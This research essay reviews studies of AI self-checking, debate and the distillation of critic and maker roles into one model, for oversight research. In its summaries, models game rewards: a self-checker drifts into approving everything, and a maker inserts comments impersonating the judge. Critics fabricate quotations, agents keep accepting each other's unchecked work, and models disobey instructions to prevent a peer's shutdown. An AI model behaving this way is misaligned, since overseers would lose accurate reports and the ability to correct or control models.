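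Training also doesn't always find the behaviour that a reward favours. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) separately trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model in different roles. One broke a claim into parts, and the other estimated how likely each part was to be true. The rewards followed a theory under which honesty should win, but the copies learned to exploit weak estimates or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives and the training method, not just the models' size. But it's hard to rule out that the models were too small to play the game.

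### When both roles update the same weights

Sharing weights can create something like a shared reward even when nobody designed one. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B model to follow instructions about things like length and required words. A checker answered yes or no to each item on a list of requirements, and the reward depended on how many items passed. In one version, the model being trained was also the checker.

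Suppose half the model's answers meet a requirement, and it approves 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Its average reward is 0.60. If it learns to meet the requirement 70% of the time, the reward rises to 0.72. But the reward also rises to 0.72 if the answers stay the same and the model starts approving 54% of the bad ones. A separate, fixed checker would rule out the second route, although the maker could still learn to fool it.

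Over 400 training steps without safeguards, the self-checking model's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can mark, even as the model's measured reward improved. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse".

Another run used a frozen copy of the starting model as the checker. This copy had all the starting model's blind spots but couldn't become more lenient. After 200 steps, the trained model scored 73.8%, almost exactly its starting score. So a weak checker that shared the maker's blind spots was enough to make training useless, and updating the checker along with the maker seems to have made training harmful. The runs had different lengths, so this comparison separates the two effects only roughly, but I know of no cleaner one.

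Dash and colleagues then added three safeguards. They trained the checker on examples with known labels, trained it on its own confident verdicts about recent answers, and penalised it for yes verdicts on items in answers that failed overall. With all three, accuracy reached 77.0% after 100 steps.

Larger outside models did better as checkers, raising accuracy to between 84% and 85%. But they were stronger models, and those runs were five times as long, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of separate weights.

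### Opposed rewards in one network

A shared network can keep its roles opposed if the reward comes from outside the network. The best evidence is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model acts as judge and sets the reward.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems as the maker and, under a different prompt, criticised the solutions as the critic. Training in both roles updated the same weights. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen and voted eight times on whether to accept each solution. The maker's reward was r, the share of votes to accept, and the critic's was 1 − r.

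The researchers compared this with two ways of training the maker alone. In one, the baseline, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, a program compared the final answer with the known one, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with known answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two.

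The gain of two percentage points is modest and comes from only three baseline runs and four debate runs. After accuracy peaked in the baseline, it fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became increasingly unreliable. The maker had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two points because a developer without the right answers couldn't tell when to stop training the baseline.

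The critic behaved much as expected from the payoff table. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it got no reward for conceding. It pointed out steps that the maker had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the judge was weakened, it invented quotations. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every exchange and accuracy collapsed, so the main experiments limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words.

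The researchers also tested whether the reward could overcome bad instructions. They told the maker to give wrong answers and the critic to push a weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. The maker still reached roughly its usual peak accuracy, although the critic kept fabricating errors. This is mildly reassuring about collusion, but a prompt is much easier to override than an aim a model has learned.

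Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. The DeepMind team looked for this by pairing makers and critics from different points in training. Win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of the run, with no clear cycling.

None of this shows that the finished model can check its own work. At deployment, the team would keep only the maker's first answer and discard the critic, and the main measurements cover the accuracy of that answer, not how often the model finds faults. The team also accepts that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with a model that doesn't collude and to ensure throughout training that it has nothing to gain from colluding.

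### Does the critic need training?

Most of the benefit may come from having any critic, trained or not. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without training a model. It sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a judge score every pair. It then simulated training by favouring the solutions that scored well and the critiques that lowered scores most.

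This method, best-of-n sampling, draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If a pool of N candidates is ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of ending up with the candidate at rank k is

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n.

The first term is the chance that nothing drawn ranks above k, and the second is the chance that everything drawn ranks below k. With 50 candidates, best-of-10 picks the top candidate about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw. Changing n for one role at a time shows the effect of stronger pressure on that role.

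The main tests covered 28 problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles and a weaker judge. On coding problems, choosing solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but favouring the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. The experiment is cheap compared with a training run, but it still cost about $500 per question when it included rebuttals.

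This doesn't necessarily conflict with the DeepMind study, where preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. Those runs used best-of-n, which can only select from what a model already produces for each problem, so it can't develop a trick that works on every problem, like impersonating the judge. A fixed critic might therefore be enough under light pressure but fail once the maker has had thousands of chances to learn how to get past it. The sampling was also too noisy to rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

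### Agents that stop asking for evidence

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied what happens to learned approval after the reward for it stops. Two agents repeatedly tested separate pieces of code, then judged each other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete test log. But messages could hold only 200 characters and the logs were thousands of characters long, so the agents could obey the rule only by rejecting everything.

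Agents earned points for correct verdicts, and accepting was usually the correct verdict because the work was usually correct. Agents that had never received a reward never both accepted in the same round. With the reward, the two agents in a pair began accepting each other's short summaries. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 histories of such pairs at the second mutual acceptance, then continued them under different conditions.

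| What happened next | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continued: both accepted | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learned that the reward had stopped: both accepted | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stopped and both memories wiped: both accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stopped and one agent replaced: remaining agent accepted | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward stopped and one agent replaced: new agent accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

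Agents kept the habit of mutual acceptance after the incentive ended and after their partner was replaced. If the reward continued after a replacement, mutual acceptance also returned. For GPT-6-Luna, it became established within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with one experienced agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new ones. A 10-point penalty with a message naming the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's rate to 19%, but the other two models' rates stayed above 80%.

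"Collusion" seems a strong word for this. When Cahyono let the full logs through and planted faulty work, agents with the habit accepted it in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek, and 2 of 45 for Gemini. They could still recognise bad work when they had the evidence, so a shared mistake doesn't explain their behaviour.

A wish to protect partners doesn't explain this well either. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner's complete log had arrived, and warned that the partner would lose 10 points if the agent said no. All 60 answers were truthful, although the same agents had accepted the work in 50 of the 60 verdicts. Similarly, OpenAI's models often admitted failures when confessions were rewarded separately. In another test, partners said their work might be wrong and asked for a favour in return for having accepted the agents' work earlier.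 The agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

So these agents had learned to accept weak evidence, and an auditor who asked them directly would have found out, because they didn't hide it. But an auditor who only announced that the reward had ended, and took continued approval as a sign of loyalty between the agents, would have been wrong. Testing for learned approval requires retraining the checker under a new reward or wiping its memory.

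The habit was easy to remove here because it was stored in the conversation. Reinforcement learning, or distillation on transcripts like these, could put the same habit into a model's weights, where starting a fresh session wouldn't remove it. This is an extrapolation, because Cahyono trained no models and most of the results come from one kind of task.

### Whether a merged model has to collude

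Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that all eight models they tested sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to keep another model from being shut down. A replication with five of those models confirmed the tendency but found it about as strong towards human colleagues at risk of losing their jobs.

The roles in a merged model can fail together without colluding. If the model lacks the knowledge to recognise an error, both roles can miss it, whatever the training rewards. If the model could recognise the error, training that rewards approval can still teach it not to check. Dash and colleagues' model became too permissive in this way, with no messages passed between the roles and no sign of a plan.

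Showing that the model's checking role is protecting its proving role would need separate evidence. For example, the model might report an error when it can't tell who wrote the proof, but pass the proof and deny the problem when it can. Until a merged model shows that pattern, its developer should suspect that a missed error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge or a badly designed reward.

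## What a different model, a fresh session or outside evidence adds

If a model misses an error because of a gap in its knowledge, a better reward may not be enough. The obvious remedy is a checker with different knowledge, which, according to the blind-spot argument, means another model. A developer could also use a fresh session of the same model, which takes fewer resources, or a check that doesn't depend on any model's judgment, such as looking up a source or running a proof checker.

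### Relatives and strangers as checkers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues compared three kinds of checker: the model that wrote the answer, another model from the same family, and a model from a different family. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including sudoku, competition mathematics and general knowledge.

To measure how useful a checker is, they imagined a maker that keeps answering a question until the checker accepts an answer. With enough attempts, the chance of ending on a right answer is roughly the checker's precision, the share of the answers it accepts that are right. The verifier gain is the improvement over the maker alone:

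gain = precision − a

precision = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

Here, a is the maker's accuracy, and t and f are the shares of right and wrong answers that the checker accepts. Suppose the maker is right half the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Precision is then 75%, a gain of 25 points. If the checker shares the maker's blind spots and accepts 60% of wrong answers, the gain falls to 10 points.

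Gains from checking were smallest when a model checked its own answers, a little larger when it checked those of other models in its family, and largest when it checked those of other families. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself and other models in its family. Better solvers accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families.

These averages probably overstate the advantage of an outsider, because the three kinds of checker were judging different makers. A strong model's answers are mostly right, so a checker can improve on them only a little. If a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them, keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy by about 20 points for a maker that is right half the time, but by only 5.5 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Strong reasoning models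 had also already checked some of their own work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

The direction is probably right, though. After Jin and colleagues adjusted for how hard each model's errors were to spot, the models still accepted their own errors more readily, even in fresh sessions. Lu and colleagues found that checkers from other families accepted more wrong answers when the maker's written solutions resembled their own. So a developer should look for a checker that solves problems differently, and a different model family is only a rough guide to that. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles, and less with factual recall, where the checker needs to know the same fact as the maker.

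### A fresh session or another company's model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) compared these two options directly in an experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, and in separate sessions it planted five errors in each. Claude and three outside models reviewed the 30 pieces in 900 sessions, and a program compared the faults they reported with the 150 planted errors.

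The table shows averages across reviews. F1 combines the first two columns and is low if either is low. The same-session reviewers also saw the original request, while the others saw only the finished work.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reported faults that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session, second pass | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
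| Claude, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

The fresh session did not do significantly better than the same session, and GPT-5.4 did not do significantly better than the fresh session. Only the second pass in the same conversation differed significantly from the fresh session, and it did worse.

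Song's test may understate what a fresh session is worth. Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the conversation that produced the work presumably contained no reasoning in their favour. With a real mistake, a reviewer that reads the conversation also reads why the maker thought it was right. This difference could explain why Song's result seems to conflict with the large benefit that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own patches in a fresh session.

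In the first run, one fresh Claude session and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh Claude sessions found 42.7%. The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was better at finding these errors, rather than because the two models differ. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 of the 150 errors in that run, as many as the two Claude sessions combined. Two GPT-5.4 reviews also did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair led by 4.1 points, which could be chance. Song says that the experiment can't separate a reviewer's ability from its difference from the maker.

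Some evidence suggests that using a different model also matters. Two fresh Claude sessions both found 52% of the errors that either found. The overlap was 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude did best on code, but every outside model beat it on the tutorials. Still, in the first run Claude and GPT-5.4 found 35 of the same errors, while independent reviewers would have shared about 24 (a correlation of about 0.31).

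The study is a single-author preprint with serious data problems, which Song describes in detail. Claude transcribed the records of its own reviews, and no raw output survives to check them against. Song threw out one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The three fresh-session runs varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline figure comes from one of the better combinations. Even so, the worst mixed pair found 44.7%, slightly more than the best pair of Claude sessions. The program may also have missed some of Claude's findings, because it looked for Korean keywords and 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. That would make the mixed pair look better than it was.

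Outside reviewers also raise false alarms. Song attributed about 9% of these false alarms to the reviewer's own training, and most of those were complaints that one of the maker's features or tools didn't exist. A reviewer whose training didn't cover a recent tool will report it as an error.

### How often different models make the same mistake

How much a second model helps depends on how much its errors overlap with the first one's. Their agreement rate is a poor measure of this overlap, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent.

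Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure they call CAPA. For multiple-choice questions with k options, it has three steps:

1. Work out the observed agreement, c_obs, which is the chance that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions. It uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two different wrong answers count as disagreement.
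2. Work out the agreement to expect from independent models, c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option.
3. Calculate CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical, fully confident ones. If two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they agree on 85% of the questions, their CAPA is about 0.57.

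When Goel and colleagues had models judge written answers, the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. The researchers then compared 130 models and found that more capable models made mistakes more like one another's, even when they came from different developers.

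Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models matched more often, whoever made them. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this trend, since two good models would both give the true answer and be marked wrong.

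Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families was worth only about 2.2 independent votes, and it was hardly better than its best member on one dataset and worse on the other two. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation (0.60) was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These tests counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared "errors"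 may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the panel was worth only 2.0 independent votes on a separate task with fixed answers.

Newer models show the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three inexpensive 2026 language models with Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Despite the difference in design, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer on the errors it made most confidently, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. The companies' more expensive models made those errors too. Human ratings again defined what was right. The models marked work more harshly than people did on most of the graded scales, so part of the overlap may come from a shared marking standard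 that differs from the raters'.

### Why accuracy can matter more than family

Suppose a developer does find a less correlated checker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the number of joint misses may hardly change. They had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. When the two models wrongly accept different shares of false claims, p₁ and p₂, the earlier formula for joint failures becomes

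p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

A more accurate second model can reduce shared errors more than a less correlated one. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.36. Both then accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing the second model with an equally accurate one that lowers r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 12% of false claims reduces it to 7.1%.

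Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes more sense to test a particular pair than to choose by family.

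Those figures came from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's activations whether a claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues compared two probes with the two models' written verdicts, after adjusting the verdicts so that both methods accepted claims equally often. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the verdicts' (0.28 against 0.25), even though probes can pick up information that a model doesn't put into words. The two probes were wrong together on fewer false claims (9.1% against 13.3%), but nearly all of that improvement came from their greater accuracy. The comparison also favoured the probes, because they had trained on labelled claims and the verdicts involved no such training.

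In these tests, two models judged fixed claims that neither had written. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors could be more correlated when one model checks another's work.

A different model can also be useful as a teacher. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the students improved most when the two made different mistakes. Some questions were answered correctly by the weak teacher but incorrectly by a version of the student trained on the correct answers. The students trained by the weak teacher got 42% of these right. Some of that could be luck, but it suggests that distilling two different models into one can preserve part of the second model's knowledge, though a good deal is lost.

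### When a judge can use what the checker reports

A checker is useful only if the judge can use its objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The judge decided whether a solution to a coding or logic problem was right. In one condition, called consultancy, it saw only the maker's defense of its solution. In the other, it also saw arguments from a critic, which could agree or disagree.

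The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last column shows how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Change in judge's score | Judge checked for itself: without critic, with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
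| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 (logic) | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67%, 53% |

Two conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two: the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections. If the critic reports that step 14 fails for n = 3, for example, a useful judge tries n = 3 in that step. The judges in the last two pairings more often just summarised the objection. Both conditions failed together, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. Five pairings is also a small sample.

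None of this required an outside model. The debater and judge came from the same company in every pairing. Each pairing lists only one debater, so the critic was apparently a copy of the maker. The critic could still help because the models were better at judging solutions than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of problems, but as verifiers they were 76% to 91% accurate. The critic's mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong solutions, as the blind-spot argument would predict, but they were few enough for a weaker judge to benefit.

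Most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in the three pairings where debate helped. A second defender of the solution, which adds computation but no criticism, didn't help as much as the critic did in the coding pairing where the critic had helped.

### The same weights with better evidence

Substituting 3 for n is one way to get evidence, and a checker with tools can get much more. *VeriHarness*, from October 2026, keeps the maker's own model as the checker but changes what it can look at. The tasks are long office jobs, such as producing financial models, legal memos and spreadsheets, for which no simple test exists.

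The system starts with ten attempts at the same task. One session of the model looks for points on which the attempts disagree and checks them against the source files. Another session tries to disprove the points on which all ten agree. Neither sees the other's notes. A third session reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

In the paper's example, the task asks for a company's revenue in 2025. Two attempts report 100 million dollars, citing a draft report, and another reports 120 million, citing the final one. A vote would have chosen 100 million, but the first session finds from the version history that the final report replaced the draft. The second session finds in the source data that the currency is euros, so every attempt had the currency wrong.

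Shared errors of this kind were common. When ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most frequent answer was right in only 47%. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
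| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model with the same tools but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best possible choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Voting helped very little, as the correlations between copies would suggest. About half of the improvement in choosing an attempt came from access to the files, and the rest came from the procedure and a library of written checks. People wrote these checks, so some of the benefit comes from human knowledge of how such work goes wrong. In other tests, the model wrote its own checks after seeing a grader's feedback on its failures, and these worked better than the human-written ones.

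The gains came mainly from cases where the attempts disagreed. On the APEX-Agents benchmark with Opus, choosing an attempt gained 6.1 points where the ten attempts gave different answers and 0.6 where they gave the same one. In about 70% of the shared errors that survived, the second session had checked a correct earlier result, but the mistake was in a later step. The checker tended to stop looking at the same point as the makers. Evidence therefore reduces the damage from a blind spot, but the model still decides where to look, and the same blind spot can affect that decision.

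### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker removes that decision because it examines every step. In Lean, for example, an author writes the theorem and the proof in a precise language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. The kernel isn't rewarded for its verdicts, and it didn't learn its rules from the text that language models train on. Any bugs it has should be unrelated to the kinds of mistake that language models make.

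A recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which ran to 17 million lines of Lean (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed by computer both that proof and a shorter version of 76,000 lines (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

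No human referee could read 17 million lines, and a second language model asked to look for a flaw might have missed the same ones as the first. With Lean, people can know that the theorem is true without following the argument, as long as they trust the kernel and read the statement and the definitions it uses.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. Lean's mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, because every expression in the language must have a value. Lean would still reject the cancellation in step 14. But if the theorem itself contained a division by n − 3, Lean would evaluate that expression as 0 when n is 3, without reporting an error, and this may not be what the mathematician meant. A model that translates an ordinary theorem into Lean can also produce a statement with the wrong meaning, and the kernel can't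 detect that.

The larger limit is that most work has no formal specification. Nobody can define in Lean what it means for a legal memo to be sound or for a report to use the right source.

### A ranking, with some guesswork

Few of these studies tried two remedies on the same work, so ranking the remedies means comparing results from very different tasks. Formal proof checkers clearly come first wherever they apply, because they are the only option here whose errors should be unrelated to those of the model that produced the work.

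Evidence from sources, calculations and tests probably comes second. VeriHarness improved results without changing the model, and the judges that benefited from critics were the ones that checked the objections. But none of these studies compared a same-model checker that has good evidence with an outside model that has none, so ranking evidence second is partly a guess.

A more accurate model from another family comes third. Its accuracy seems to matter at least as much as its being from another family, since mixing families did little to reduce joint misses in Gorbett and colleagues' tests and GPT-5.4 did well on its own in Song's.

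A fresh session ranks fourth because it can't supply missing knowledge, but it takes so little effort that a developer should use one anyway. Extra judges of similar ability, a weaker model chosen only because it is different, and another pass in the same conversation rank near the bottom. In Song's experiment, another pass in the same conversation made results worse.

Neither of the two top-ranked remedies needs a second network, so distillation can preserve both. A merged model that still runs its proofs through Lean, or still opens the source file to check a figure, keeps the most independent checks available to it. It loses them if the developer trains it to answer directly and removes the tool calls along with the debate.

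## How to test a distilled checker against separate ones

As of early December 2026, no study seems to have directly compared a distilled model with the protocol it came from, though several recent ones come close.

### The nearest comparisons

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. In each run, language models identified when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt the computer's state at that moment and ran the official tests to see whether the solution was right before the agent began checking it. The agents almost always checked their solutions, but on average they caught only 61.4% of the wrong ones.

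The researchers also distilled something close to a two-model protocol. Each student wrote a solution, a stronger teacher (GLM-5.2) checked and repaired it, and the student trained on the teacher's part of the record. This raised the students' accuracy by 4.5 to 8.6 points more than training on the teacher's complete runs did. But the student results cover only accuracy and how often wrong solutions became right, which mixes finding a fault with fixing it. They don't include the share of errors the students caught, or how the student and teacher together would have done on the same test.

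Other studies are less relevant. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Overtaught, Underlearned*, distilled recorded discussions between GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard into small models, but tested only the accuracy of a single unchecked answer. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, merged the instructions of 18 specialised code reviewers into one prompt for the same model, and found that the single reviewer did about as well. But they didn't train a model, and they scored the comments for qualities such as clarity and relevance instead of counting the known faults found. The distilled verifier in *Mid-Harness* (2026) was scored on how often it agreed with its teacher, so a mistake they shared would count as a success.

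Distillation papers usually report that a student kept most of the teacher's score. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that this doesn't show the student kept abilities such as checking its own work or recovering from its own errors.

### Five arrangements to compare

For a direct test, a developer could run a critique or debate protocol with copies of one model, then distil the protocol into another copy. Using a smaller student, as AgentArk mostly did, would mix up the effects of merging the roles with those of using a weaker model.

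| Arrangement | Maker | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled model alone | Distilled model | The same model in the same reply, if it checks at all |
| Distilled model with a fresh check | Distilled model | Distilled model in a fresh session |
| Protocol with copies | Original model | A copy of the original model |
| Protocol with an outsider | Original model | A model from another family |
| Original model with a fresh check | Original model | Original model in a fresh session |

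The main test compares the distilled model alone with the protocol with copies. If the distilled model does worse, comparing the two fresh-check arrangements helps explain why. They differ only in the weights, so a gap between them on the same errors would mean that distillation had changed the model's ability to check. If there is no gap, the model can still find errors when asked but doesn't look for them while answering.

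The outsider should be about as good as the original model at finding errors in other models' work. Otherwise a better checker could be mistaken for a more independent one, a problem that made the cross-model review experiment with Claude and GPT-5.4 hard to interpret.

All five arrangements should also get the same amount of computation per problem, counting both the text the models read and the text they write. In *VeRA* (2026), for example, a single GPT-5.2 judge and a debate each assessed 195 answers, 137 of them wrong. The judge accepted an average of 24.7 wrong answers per run and the debate 3.0, so the judge caught 82% of the wrong answers and the debate caught 98%. But the debate used up to 25 model calls per answer and the judge used one, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra calls.

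The distilled model could use its spare computation for longer reasoning or several attempts. Testing it with its normal amount of computation would also be useful, since saving computation is the main reason to distil.

### Why accuracy can't replace a count of errors

Suppose the original model and the distilled model each attempt 1,000 problems. The original gets 600 right. Of its 400 errors, 200 are obvious and 200 are subtle. Its checker catches 80% of the obvious errors and 40% of the subtle ones. Distillation removes 150 of the obvious errors, which raises accuracy to 75%. The table shows what happens if the checker still catches the same share of each kind of error, and what happens if it gets worse.

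| | Accuracy before checking | Obvious errors caught | Subtle errors caught | Share of all errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 160 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 60% | 160 |
| Distilled, checker equally good | 75% | 40 of 50 | 80 of 200 | 48% | 130 |
| Distilled, checker worse | 75% | 30 of 50 | 40 of 200 | 28% | 180 |

Both distilled models have the same accuracy, but one misses 130 errors and the other misses 180, more than before distillation. A developer couldn't tell them apart by accuracy alone.

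The share of errors caught can also mislead. It falls from 60% to 48% in the middle row even though the checker is as good as before, because the remaining errors are harder to find. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make fewer surface-level errors, and that how well others detect mistakes in an answer depends heavily on how strong the model that wrote it is. Showing every checker the same saved set of errors avoids this problem.

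The terminal agents showed a similar pattern. The four with final accuracy above 75% caught between 49% and 58% of their own errors, while the six less accurate agents caught between 63% and 72%. GPT-5.5 ended with 78.7% of tasks right and caught 49.6% of its errors, while Qwen3.5-9B ended with 26.6% right and caught 69.8%. This doesn't show that Qwen is the better checker, because each agent checked its own work and GPT-5.5's errors may have been subtler. Final accuracy was much more closely related to how successfully the agents repaired the errors they caught (a correlation of 0.98).

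Accuracy can also fall while a model goes on recognising errors. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher had to continue from a student's flawed partial solutions. As these got longer, the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell from 82% to 29%. Yet between 73% and 81% of the errors the teacher flagged were real, whether or not it could usually recover from the student's mistakes. (This measures how often its objections were valid, not how many errors it found.)

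### What to count

The first measure is the share of real errors caught. A checker should get credit only if it identifies the actual fault, since it could reject the forty-step proof over a harmless phrase and miss the error in step 14. *FindTheFlaws* tests separately whether a model can tell flawed solutions from correct ones and whether it can identify the flaw. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at the first task but worse at the second.

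The test should report the false alarm rate, the share of correct work that the checker rejects, alongside that number. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) describes a four-agent system that caught 82.7% of security vulnerabilities in one test, slightly more than a fine-tuned model did. But it also flagged 85% of the safe code, and flagging code at random at that rate would have caught about as many vulnerabilities.

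Researchers should set the counting rules before the test, including how to treat cases in which a checker gives no verdict. In *TeamBench* (2026), a test of agents with separate roles, the rate at which verifiers accepted bad work was 49.4% among cases with a verdict and 22.3% after the researchers added 942 cases without one. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but using one for a distilled checker and the other for separate checkers would make the comparison badly misleading.

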